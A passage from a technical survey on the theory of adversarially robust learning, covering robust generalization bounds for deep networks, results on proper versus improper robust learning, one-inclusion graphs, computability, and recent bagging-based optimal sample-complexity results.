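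*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for networks of any depth, which first circulated in 2022. The method uses a covering number, the size of the smallest finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. Shorter lists give lower Rademacher complexity.

In ordinary learning, one compares two networks at the same training input. Under attack, the worst points for the two networks usually differ. Xiao, Fan and colleagues compare both networks at x̄, the worst point of whichever has the higher worst-case loss. The other network's loss at x̄ is at most its own worst-case loss, so the two worst-case losses differ by at most the difference between the two losses at x̄. This bound does not require a formula for x̄.

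Two networks with similar weights have similar losses at every point, including x̄, so it is enough to cover the weights. A list that covers one layer's weights has a logarithm proportional to the number of weights in the layer, and the complexity bound takes the square root of that number. For Euclidean attacks, the bound is of order

(B + r) · m · √(L log L) · M₁ · … · M_L / √n,

where m is now the largest layer width, counting the input, and Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). For ℓ∞ attacks there is an additional factor of √d, and B is the largest pixel value instead of the length. The lower bound in the same paper has no factor for width or depth, so the truth may lie well below the upper bound.

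Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed the factor m. They build the list from sparse matrices. If the absolute weights in a layer sum to a, an average of k matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of a or −a, approximates the layer with an error of at most a/√k in Frobenius norm. The approximation is therefore good at every input of limited length, wherever the attacker moves it. The number of such averages depends on the width only through m^(2k), so the width enters the bound only through a logarithm. Up to logarithms and the slopes of the loss and the activation functions, the gap is at most

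(B̃ · s₁ · … · s_L / √n) · ( Σ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sⱼ is the spectral norm of layer j and B̃ is the length of the longest input after the attack. Replacing B̃ with B gives a bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 for learning without an attacker.

| Bound | Hidden layers | Loss | Extra growth at fixed norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | one | surrogate | logarithmic |
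| Awasthi and colleagues | one | true worst case | √(d·m) |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues | any number | true worst case | m |
| Xiao, Sun and colleagues | any number | true worst case | logarithmic |

The lower bound of Yin and colleagues, which has a factor of √d, is consistent with the logarithmic bound because B̃ can be as large as B + r√d under an ℓ∞ attack. The logarithmic bound can also depend on width through the norms. For a 512 × 512 matrix of independent Gaussian weights, a/s is about 4,600. Dividing by the square root of 50,000, the number of training images, leaves a factor of about 20 for that layer alone. The bound also doesn't fully match the one for ordinary learning, since a later version of the 2017 bound replaces a with a norm that can be smaller by a factor of up to √d. Xiao, Sun and colleagues consider the difference minor.

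Later work applies the same complexity measure to other architectures. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) covers networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimization algorithm, and *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) covers transformers that perform regression on examples in their input.

### Comparison with measured gaps

Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained 88 networks of the VGG type, a standard image architecture, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The attack radius was 8/255, with 20 attack steps in training and 40 in testing. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 the errors were:

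| Training | Error measured | Training set | Test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The bounds may explain the difference between the first and third rows. Across the experiments, adversarially trained networks had a larger product of weight norms, relative to their margins, than ordinarily trained ones. This is a correlation, but it fits the formula. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced both the norms and the gap, but it also made the training set harder to fit, and training failed completely at a decay of 0.01.

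The third and fourth rows come from the same weights, so the norms cannot explain why the gap more than doubles. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute the increase to the other factors in their bound, which are larger under attack. Most of that difference is the width factor m, which *Bridging the Gap* showed to be unnecessary. The attack only replaces B with B̃ in the tighter bound if the margins are equal. For CIFAR-10 images with a typical pixel value of 0.5, this raises the bound by about 6%. Any further increase in the bound has to come from smaller margins at the attacked points.

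The absolute values of the bounds are even less informative. Xiao, Fan and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ for their CIFAR-10 networks, while the gap in error can be at most 1. With the same norms and margins, reducing such a bound to 1 would take about 10¹⁸ times as many images. Norm-based bounds for ordinary training are also far too large, so the attack is not the only cause. Both kinds of bound are loose partly because they cover every network within the norm limits, regardless of which one training chooses. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes.

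## Which classes of classifiers can be learned robustly at all?

The norm-based bounds assume a limit on the weights of a network, so they don't cover an arbitrary class of classifiers F. In ordinary learning, F is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, in which case empirical risk minimization learns it. A finite d also ensures that a finite number of examples can guarantee a low robust risk, but the learner may have to output a classifier outside F.

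### Classes that RERM can learn

RERM succeeds whenever the class of robust error functions has a finite VC dimension. Each of these functions takes an example (x, y) and returns 1 if its classifier is wrong somewhere in U(x). The number of examples RERM needs grows linearly with this VC dimension, so it depends on how far an attack can raise the dimension above d.

Cullina and colleagues showed that a norm-bounded attack does not raise the VC dimension for halfspaces, because it reduces every example's margin by the same amount. A positive example is robustly correct if it lies on the positive side of a shifted boundary, and a negative example if it lies on the negative side of a boundary shifted the other way. Both shifted boundaries define halfspaces, so the number of error patterns on n examples grows only polynomially with n, even though U(x), the set of allowed perturbations of x, is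 infinite.

If U(x) never contains more than k points, then n examples involve at most nk points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label these points in at most (enk/d)^d ways. The labels determine which examples have robust errors, so the class can produce all 2^n error patterns only if 2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d, which fails once n exceeds a constant multiple of d·log k. For d = 10, the largest n that satisfies this inequality is 153 at k = 1,000 and 260 at k = 1,000,000. A sample of order d·log k is therefore enough for RERM, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Montasser attributes this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour.

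The bound can be large despite the logarithm. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so k can be as large as 17^3,072. Its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600, which makes the bound larger than the one for ordinary learning by a factor of that order.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. The smallest version of their construction has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets are balls that do not overlap. The class has three classifiers, f₁, f₂ and f₃, where fᵢ outputs −1 at one hidden point inside the ball around xᵢ and +1 everywhere else.

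| Classifier | Robust at x₁? | Robust at x₂? | Robust at x₃? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | no | yes | yes |
| f₂ | yes | no | yes |
| f₃ | yes | yes | no |
| Majority vote of the three | yes | yes | yes |

The data distribution is uniform over two of the three inputs, and the learner does not know which two. The classifier whose hidden point lies in the ball around the third input has zero robust risk. If the learner sees only the example x₁, it can rule out f₁, but f₂ and f₃ fit the example equally well. One of them has robust risk 0 and the other 1/2, so a proper learner has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4.

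With a few more examples the learner would see both inputs and choose correctly, so Montasser and colleagues use 3n balls to make a learner with n examples fail. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n balls, and each classifier has a hidden point in each of its chosen balls. No two classifiers share a hidden point. The distribution is uniform over the centres of 2n of the balls, so the learner has seen at most half of them. For any learner that picks its classifier from the class, there is such a distribution on which its expected robust risk is at least 1/4, and its risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

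The VC dimension stays at 1 because no two points can receive all four pairs of labels. If both points belong to the same classifier, no classifier outputs −1 at only one of them. If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier outputs −1 at both.

For n = 100 the class has about 4 × 10^81 classifiers. Of these, 9 × 10^58 perfectly fit a sample of 100 different inputs, but only one of those has zero robust risk. The ordinary error doesn't help the learner choose among them, because every classifier is correct at every centre.

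The full class contains a separate block of balls for each sample size n, so that for every n there is a block where n examples leave too many candidate classifiers. Each ball contains infinitely many points, enough for all the hidden points the construction needs. Classifiers built for one block output −1 at the centres of the balls in every other block, so choosing a classifier from the wrong block does not help. The VC dimension of the full class is still 1.

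By the same count, proper learners cannot avoid the factor log k. A block for n examples needs fewer than 2^(3n) hidden points per ball, so perturbation sets of k points are large enough to make a proper learner with about (log₂ k)/3 examples fail, even though d = 1.

The class is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether natural classes, such as networks with a particular architecture, behave this way. Some classes do not, since Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that proper robust learning works for any class with finite VC dimension and a finite projection number. The projection number is the smallest q ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in F, some member of F agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/q of them dissent. It is 2 for thresholds on the line, because the median threshold always agrees with the vote. It is infinite for the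 class with hidden points, because the vote of many classifiers from one block is +1 throughout the block's balls with almost no dissent, but no member of the class is +1 throughout them.

### Learning with a vote

The last row of the table shows how an improper learner can escape. A hidden point fools only one of the three classifiers, so the other two outvote it. Montasser and colleagues prove that this idea works in general: for any perturbation sets, an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, their learner does the following with n examples:

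1. It runs RERM on every subset of about d examples and collects the resulting classifiers.
2. It replaces each example with all of its perturbations, which may be infinitely many. It then groups the points that all the collected classifiers label identically and keeps one point from each group. The number of groups is finite and at most about n^(d·d*), where d* is the dual VC dimension.
3. It applies boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a vote. In each round it picks a collected classifier with a weighted error below 1/3 on the remaining points, then raises the weight of the points that this classifier gets wrong.
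4. It stops when at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point. Their vote then makes no robust errors on the training sample.
5. It keeps about d* of the chosen classifiers, selected so that the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at every point. The majority is still right everywhere.

Step 3 needs a suitable classifier for every possible weighting. For any weighting, standard VC theory guarantees that there are about d weighted points such that any classifier in F that is right on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points is a perturbation of some training example. RERM on those training examples returns a classifier that is right on all of their perturbations, including the selected points, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

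The factor d·d* comes from the last step. The final vote has about d* members, each determined by about d examples, so s ≈ d·d* examples determine the whole classifier. This is a sample compression scheme, and the other n − s examples serve as a test set. The calculation for finite classes then applies, with n − s test examples and at most n^s possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

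(s · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

Suppose d = 10, ε = δ = 0.05, and every hidden constant is 1. If d* = 10, the bound requires about 20,000 examples. If d* = 2,047, the largest value possible for this d, the bound requires about 6.4 million. The computation is impractical in both cases, since even with 20,000 examples, step 1 alone would take more than 10^36 runs of RERM. In 2026, Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the factor d* from the sample size.

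In the agnostic setting, the learner uses RERM to find the largest part of the sample that some classifier in F fits robustly, then boosts on that part.

### Finite VC dimension is not necessary

In ordinary learning, a class with infinite VC dimension is never learnable, but a strong attacker can make it robustly learnable by reducing the number of classifiers that can achieve low robust risk. For example, let F contain every possible classifier, and let the attacker replace any input with any other. Every non-constant classifier then has a robust risk of 1, so in the realizable setting one of the two constant classifiers must be correct, and a single example shows which.

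*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a less extreme example. The inputs have infinitely many coordinates, F is the class of halfspaces through the origin, and the attacker can change every coordinate except the first m. F has infinite VC dimension, but a learner can ignore the coordinates the attacker can change and learn a halfspace in the remaining m dimensions from about m examples.

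In such cases the learner has to know the perturbation sets of inputs outside its sample. Montasser and colleagues show this with a class built from triples of points. In each triple, every classifier labels a as +1 and b as −1, but c can have either label. A coin flip decides whether the attacker can move a to c or b to c. A learner who knows all the perturbation sets gives c the label of the point that can be moved there, and needs no examples. A learner who knows them only at the training inputs has to guess in every triple it has not seen. For any sample size, some choice of perturbation sets gives this learner an expected robust risk of at least 1/6.

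Montasser and colleagues call learners of this second kind "local". Local learners include adversarial training and the 2019 boosting method. This limitation does not prevent classes with finite VC dimension from being learned, since the boosting method learns all of them, but the class in the example with triples has infinite VC dimension.

### The one-inclusion graph

A complete answer must depend on both F and U. The 2022 characterization adapts the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. In their version, each vertex is a labelling that F can produce on n fixed inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single input. Directing every edge defines a learner. If the labels of n − 1 inputs leave two possible labellings of all n, the learner predicts the remaining label using the labelling that the edge points to.

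Under attack the learner sees a perturbation z instead of the input x. Two perturbations of the same x would lead to two different graphs and possibly to two different predictions. Montasser and colleagues therefore build one graph in advance for all inputs:

- Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples that some classifier in F labels robustly.
- An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z.
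- The direction of the edge decides how the learner labels z after seeing the n − 1 shared examples.

When the learner trains on all but one example of a dataset, it makes a robust error on the held-out example if some edge for that example points away from the dataset. The best learner of this kind chooses the edge directions to minimize the largest number of such examples in any dataset. With 2n − 1 training examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

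As a small example, take two pairs of inputs, (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂). The attacker can move both u₁ and v₁ to a point w₁, and both u₂ and v₂ to w₂. Each classifier gives one label to the whole of the first group (u₁, v₁, w₁) and one label to the whole of the second, in any combination. Consider datasets that contain one input from each pair, with u labelled +1 and v labelled −1. There are four of them:

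| Dataset | Neighbour through w₁ | Neighbour through w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ (+1), u₂ (+1) | v₁ (−1), u₂ (+1) | u₁ (+1), v₂ (−1) |
| u₁ (+1), v₂ (−1) | v₁ (−1), v₂ (−1) | u₁ (+1), u₂ (+1) |
| v₁ (−1), u₂ (+1) | u₁ (+1), u₂ (+1) | v₁ (−1), v₂ (−1) |
| v₁ (−1), v₂ (−1) | u₁ (+1), v₂ (−1) | v₁ (−1), u₂ (+1) |

The datasets form a square with four edges. A learner that has seen u₁ and must label w₂ has no information about the second pair, so it must guess, and the direction of the edge represents its guess. Each edge points away from one dataset, so the four datasets average one outgoing edge each. Therefore, however the learner guesses, at least one dataset has a robust error on one of its two examples.

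Montasser and colleagues use the graph to define a dimension, the largest n for which the graph has a finite part where every choice of directions leaves some dataset with errors on at least n/3 of its examples. With M pairs in place of two, the dimension lies between M and 3M. The lower limit follows from counting edges in the same way. The upper limit holds because an example can have an edge only if no other example in the dataset comes from its pair. A dataset therefore has at most M errors, so n/3 can be at most M.

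The pair (F, U) is robustly learnable if and only if this dimension is finite. If the dimension is D, the realizable sample complexity is at least of order D/ε and at most of order D/ε times a squared logarithmic factor.

### What is still conjectured

Checking every choice of directions is cumbersome. Montasser and colleagues conjecture that a simpler quantity, the full-degree dimension, determines the sample complexity for each fixed pair (F, U). It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset an edge at each of its n examples. This dimension is exactly M in the example with M pairs, and it equals the VC dimension when there is no attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as open in September 2026. Their rates cover the hardest U for a given class, and a particular U can be much easier.

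A second conjecture by Montasser and colleagues is that the robust shattering dimension from the 2019 paper can stay bounded while D grows without limit. This dimension is the size of the largest shattered set of points. A set is shattered if each point z is a common perturbation of two inputs, one for each label, and for every choice of labels some classifier in F assigns each point's chosen label to all perturbations of the corresponding input. The dimension is a lower bound on the sample complexity, up to constants and the dependence on ε.

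They also conjectured that D is never more than a constant times the VC dimension, and Montasser proved this in 2026.

### When the classifier must match the truth

These results all use the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, almost no class is robustly learnable for arbitrary distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with dictators, functions that return one fixed bit of the input string.

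Suppose the true function outputs either the first or the second bit of its input, and the distribution produces only strings in which these two bits are equal. A learner can't tell from samples which function is the true one. This doesn't matter for ordinary learning, because both functions have zero ordinary error. But an attacker who flips either bit reaches a string on which the two functions disagree, and any classifier is wrong there for one of them. So for any classifier, the robust risks against the two functions add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2.

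The general theorem allows a distribution that covers all strings, under which a polynomial number of examples is unlikely to distinguish two chosen functions. The only classes it does not rule out have at most two functions for each string length, and if there are two, they disagree on every string.

This does not contradict the positive result for finite VC dimension. Under the constant definition, every dictator has a robust risk of 1, as parity functions do. The learner only has to match the best dictator, so the guarantee holds trivially.

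Restricting the distribution helps. Gourdeau and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, functions that output 1 when all bits in some chosen set are 1. They assume that flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution satisfies this assumption. For strings of N bits, a learner then needs polynomially many examples if the attacker can flip on the order of log N bits. If the number of bits the attacker can flip grows faster than log N, polynomially many examples are not enough, even under the uniform distribution.

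An example shows where the logarithm comes from. A conjunction of 40 bits is true on a fraction 2^(−40) of uniformly random strings, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label 0. The sample then cannot distinguish it from a conjunction of 40 different bits. But an attacker who can flip 20 bits can make the first conjunction true, and leave the second false, on about 56% of inputs. By the same argument as for dictators, any classifier has a robust risk of at least about 28% against one of the two. With a budget of order log N, the attacker usually cannot flip enough bits to satisfy a conjunction so long that it is false on every example in a polynomial-size sample.

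A learner that may also ask for the labels of strings of its own choosing can identify a monotone conjunction exactly, and therefore robustly.

### Learners that a computer can run

The learners so far are mathematical functions that a program may not be able to compute. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require both the learner and the classifier it outputs to be programs that always halt, with no limit on running time. Their results use the constant definition.

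In the realizable setting, a simple program can learn F robustly by going through the classifiers in F until it finds one with no robust errors on the sample. This works if a program can list the classifiers in F and compute the robust error of each on any example, and if two VC dimensions are finite. The first is the VC dimension of F. The second is the VC dimension of a family of sets, one for each classifier in F, where each set contains the inputs for which that classifier gives different labels to different perturbations.

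In general, robust learnability and computable ordinary learnability do not add up to computable robust learnability. In one counterexample the inputs are the natural numbers, and the classifiers are thresholds on the even numbers that answer 1 on all odd numbers. For each logical formula i there are three inputs:

| Input | Label | Probability | Allowed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6i | 1 | 1/2 | itself and every odd number |
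| 6i + 2 | 1 | 1/6 | itself |
| 6i + 4 | 0 | 1/3 | itself, 6i + 2, and the odd number 2j + 1 whenever proof j proves formula i |

If the formula has no proof, the best classifier labels 6i + 2 as 0, which makes it robust at 6i + 4 and gives a robust risk of 1/6. If the formula has a proof, 6i and 6i + 4 share a perturbation, so the lowest-risk option is to accept an error at 6i + 4 and label 6i + 2 as 1, for a robust risk of 1/3. In both cases, the wrong label at 6i + 2 adds at least 1/6 to the robust risk. Any learner, even an improper one, whose robust risk is less than 1/6 above the best could therefore be used to decide whether an arbitrary formula has a proof, which no program can do. A program can check whether a given number is an allowed perturbation of another, but it can't always decide whether two perturbation sets overlap.

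Constructions like this need infinitely many possible inputs. Digital images of a fixed size form a finite set, so a program could in principle check every perturbation.

Being able to compute the robust error of every classifier in a class is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to learn the class robustly. In one example, no program can compute the robust error of certain classifiers, but a program can still learn the class because a simpler subclass always contains a best classifier. In another, a program can compute every robust error, but no program is a proper agnostic learner for the class.

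Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner also define a computable version of the robust shattering dimension. If a program can list the perturbation sets, this dimension must be finite for computable robust learning to be possible. But it is also finite in the example with logical formulas, so it does not characterize computable robust learnability. When they wrote, it was unresolved whether, as conjectured, the robust shattering dimension also fails to characterize robust learnability without the computability requirement.

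## Does robustness cost extra data in the worst case?

Until 2026 the best general bound on the data that robust learning needs came from the 2019 boosting method. That bound grows with d·d*, which can be exponential in the VC dimension d. Two papers have since removed the factor d*. In August 2026 Montasser proved that an improper learner in the realizable setting reaches robust risk ε with confidence 1 − δ from

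n = C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where the constant C is the same for every class, every choice of perturbation sets and every distribution. In September Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate by a different argument and added the optimal rate for the agnostic setting. No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x}, and it already needs this many examples on its hardest distributions. In the worst case, robustness therefore costs at most a constant factor in data.

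For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, with every hidden constant set to 1, the 2019 bound gives 20,000 examples even when d* = 10. The new bound gives 260 for any d*. When each perturbation set has at most k points, the new bound also removes the log k factor.

Hanneke and Shaeiri say their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange with the language models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser reports using ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several ideas and proofs.

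### Voting over resampled training sets

Both learners use bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. Here the method is RERM. Montasser's learner works as follows:

1. It draws a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1 and sets aside everything after the first t examples.
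2. It draws t examples from these with replacement. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. It runs RERM on this resample.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times and outputs the majority vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version binomial bagging. It keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on those examples. The exact form runs RERM on all 2^n subsets. Its score at a point z is the fraction of the resulting classifiers that predict +1 there, and it outputs +1 if the score is at least 1/2.

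Larsen's *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2023) shows that bagging ordinary empirical risk minimizers is optimal when there is no attacker. Bagging reduces the data needed there by at most a logarithmic factor, since a single empirical risk minimizer is already close to optimal. Under attack, a single robust empirical risk minimizer may not learn at all.

### Why one RERM can fail where the vote succeeds

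The earlier class with hidden points, on which every proper learner fails, has 300 balls for samples of size 100. Each classifier has hidden points in 100 of these balls, and the distribution covers the centres of 200 balls.

A sample of 100 examples leaves at least 100 of these 200 balls unseen. RERM may return any classifier that fits the sample, including one whose hidden points all lie in unseen balls that the distribution does produce. The robust risk of that classifier is 100/200 = 1/2. Even if RERM makes such an unlucky choice on every sample, only one classifier is wrong at a particular hidden point z. RERM can return that classifier only if all 100 draws miss its 100 balls, which happens with probability 2^(−100). On almost every sample, RERM therefore returns a classifier that is right at z, and the same holds at every other point of every ball.

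Let f_S be the classifier that RERM returns for the sample S. The two calculations average the same errors in a different order:

- The expected robust risk of one RERM is the average, over x and S, of whether f_S errs somewhere in U(x). The attacker chooses z after seeing f_S. In the example this is 1/2.
- The quantity that matters for the vote is the average, over x, of the largest fraction of samples S for which f_S errs at one and the same z in U(x). In the example this is at most 2^(−100).

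An attacker who knows the vote must find a single point that fools half of its members. Montasser shows that such points are rare for every class of finite VC dimension:

1. Fix, before drawing any sample, a rule φ that sends each input x to one of its allowed perturbations. Looking at each x only through φ(x) can't raise the VC dimension above d.
2. RERM is right at φ(x) for every training example, because in the realizable setting it is right on all of U(x). Seen through φ, it is an ordinary learner with no training errors.
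3. A known bound for such learners says that, averaged over x, the square of the fraction of samples S for which f_S errs at φ(x) is at most a constant times d/n.
4. Let φ(x) be the point of U(x) that fools the largest fraction of the classifiers f_S, or nearly the largest if no point attains it. This choice is legitimate because the fraction is an average over samples and does not depend on any one of them.
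5. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some point of U(x) fools at least half of the classifiers is at most four times the bound from step 3.

The argument fails at step 1 for a single RERM, since the worst point would have to depend on the sample. It also requires an unlimited supply of fresh samples, but the learner has only one. Montasser instead applies the result to resamples of a single sample. He compares the votes with and without a given example, using the fact that a resample omits that example with probability at least 1/e.

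### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri take a single sample of n examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly. For each example i, they run exact binomial bagging on the other n − 1 examples and check whether the vote misclassifies any point zᵢ in U(xᵢ). They prove that this happens for at most 60d of the examples, whatever the sample.

The proof uses the fact that when RERM trains on a subset containing example i, the resulting classifier is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including the witness zᵢ. So only classifiers trained without example i can err at zᵢ.

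1. Half of the 2^n subsets omit example i, and these are exactly the subsets whose vote was wrong at zᵢ. At least half of their classifiers err there. So at least a quarter of all subsets yield a classifier that errs at zᵢ.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier therefore errs at q/4 witnesses or more. No classifier errs at more than q, so at least 1/16 of the subsets must yield a classifier that errs at q/5 or more.
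3. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses (for q ≥ d). Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. Every subset that yields this pattern omits all the examples whose witnesses the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 such examples, so at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets qualify.
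5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

The proof does not depend on the size of U(x), because it uses only one point per mistake. It would fail at step 1 for a single RERM, because a mistake at zᵢ would then involve one subset instead of a quarter of the subsets.

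We can turn the count into a bound on robust risk by drawing n + 1 examples and leaving out one at random. Training on the rest and testing on the one left out is the same as training on n examples and testing on a new one. The expected robust risk is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1). For d = 10 and n = 12,000, this is 600/12,001, just under 5%.

The constant 60 has to work for every d, including d = 1, where the inequality in step 5 allows up to 56 mistakes. For d = 10 the inequality allows only 348 mistakes, which lowers the error bound to 2.9% at 12,000 examples and brings it to 5% at about 7,000. In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1), so 199 examples are enough for 5%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning by a constant factor in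 the tens. It is not known whether it does or whether the proof is just loose.

A bound on the average over samples is also weaker than a guarantee for the particular sample the learner receives. If the expected robust risk is 5%, Markov's inequality gives only the trivial bound that the risk is at most 100% with 95% confidence. Both papers solve this with a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues developed for ordinary learning in 2023. For every t from n/4 to n − 1, the learner forms the vote trained on the first t examples and tests it on example t + 1, which it has not seen. With about 3n/4 tests, the average robust risk of these votes is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ. The learner then takes a majority vote over all t. That vote can be wrong at a point only if at least half of its members are wrong there, so its robust risk is at most twice their average. Montasser's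 random choice of t has the same purpose.

### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may err on its own training examples, so the property that the counting proof relies on no longer holds. A majority vote also gives too weak a guarantee. It can err on an example as soon as half of the classifiers err at one of its perturbations, so its robust risk can be twice the average robust risk of its members. If the best classifier in the class has robust risk R* = 10%, this argument only gives a bound of about 20%.

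Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score and learn where to cut it. Their learner divides the sample into three equal parts of k examples:

1. For each t from k to 2k − 1, it computes the binomial-bagging score from the first t examples, and it averages these k scores.
2. On the last k examples, it picks the threshold with the lowest robust error.
3. It answers +1 wherever the average score is at or above the threshold.

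Choosing the threshold is easy, because only the lowest score in U(x) matters for a positive example, and only the highest for a negative one. Each example thus reduces to one number, and choosing the threshold becomes an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension 1. Learning the threshold also avoids the doubling. If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on an example equals the largest distance between the score and the correct label (0 or 1) over U(x). At least one threshold therefore has a robust error no higher than the average of this distance over examples.

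For the score itself, the proof compares examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample. The omitted examples may have more errors, but the excess is a Rademacher average over the witnesses, which is at most of order √(dn) for a class of VC dimension d. The final result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

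robust risk ≤ R* + C · ( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Since R* is at most 1, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is always enough to come within ε of the best classifier, as in ordinary learning. Fewer examples are enough when R* is small. For example, with d = 10, δ = 0.05, n = 12,000, C = 1 and R* = 1%, the excess over R* is at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points under a bound that ignores R*.

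Montasser handles the agnostic case with the boosting reduction from the 2019 paper, using the bagging learner as the weak learner. The resulting excess risk bound is of order √((d·log² n + log(1/δ))/n), which includes extra logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, log² n is about 117, so if the constants were equal, this bound would require about a hundred times as many examples as the optimal bound.

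### The price in training runs

Exact binomial bagging with 12,000 examples would take 2^12,000 runs of RERM, but in practice a random selection of subsets is enough. A sampled vote that is accurate at one point may be far off at another, and an attacker will look for points where it is off, so the vote has to be accurate everywhere at once. The number of classifiers this takes depends on how many ways different points can split them, which the dual VC dimension d* measures. A sample of order d* + log(1/δ) classifiers suffices.

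In ordinary learning, the vote has to be right only at the test input, so there is no such overhead. Larsen's version of bagging needs on the order of log n runs, and later work reduced this to three.

Montasser shows that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for some classes. For every d and every sample size, he constructs classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, the largest possible value. Any learner that calls RERM at most d* − 1 times fails on at least one of them, meaning that its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some classifier in the class has robust risk 0. For d = 10, 2,046 calls are not enough, regardless of sample size.

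The construction is easiest to follow for d = 1, where d* = 3. Every point an attacker can use has a correct label, which at most one classifier gets wrong. Suppose the learner has called RERM twice and received f₁ and f₂. Let p be the point with correct label +1 where only f₁ is wrong, and q the point with correct label −1 where only f₂ is wrong.

| Classifier | Output at p | Output at q |
|---|---|---|
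| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Any other | +1 | −1 |
| Majority of f₁, f₂ and any other | +1 | −1 |

Both returned classifiers treat p and q alike, so the learner cannot tell which one should be labeled +1. The domain contains many copies of this arrangement, each with its points in a secret random order. A new example usually comes from a copy that is absent from the training set, and on such examples the learner is wrong about half the time. With a third classifier, the majority vote is right everywhere. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong at a point. In a vote of 2^(d+1) − 1 different classifiers, the correct ones therefore always outnumber the wrong ones, but with one fewer classifier the vote can tie.

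The example also shows how badly a single RERM can perform. For d = 1, any classifier other than the target has a robust error on a new example with probability 2,999/3,000. RERM is unlikely to return the target, because on average about 3,000 other classifiers also fit the sample. For that many to fit a sample of 100, the class needs about 10^351 members. Montasser chooses the class after fixing the sample size, so the theorem does not show that one fixed class stays hard as data accumulate.

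Many natural classes need fewer runs of RERM. Montasser notes that d* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units. Even the worst classes need far fewer runs than with the 2019 method, which takes more than 10^36 for d = 10 and 20,000 examples. With constants set to 1, d* = 2,047 and 12,000 examples, Montasser's learner takes about 2,050 runs. The sampled version of binomial bagging takes about 18.5 million, because it repeats the sampling for each of 9,000 values of t. Both methods can do their runs in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting. A class with an efficient algorithm for RERM and a moderate d* therefore also has an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting.

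### Votes that stay inside the class

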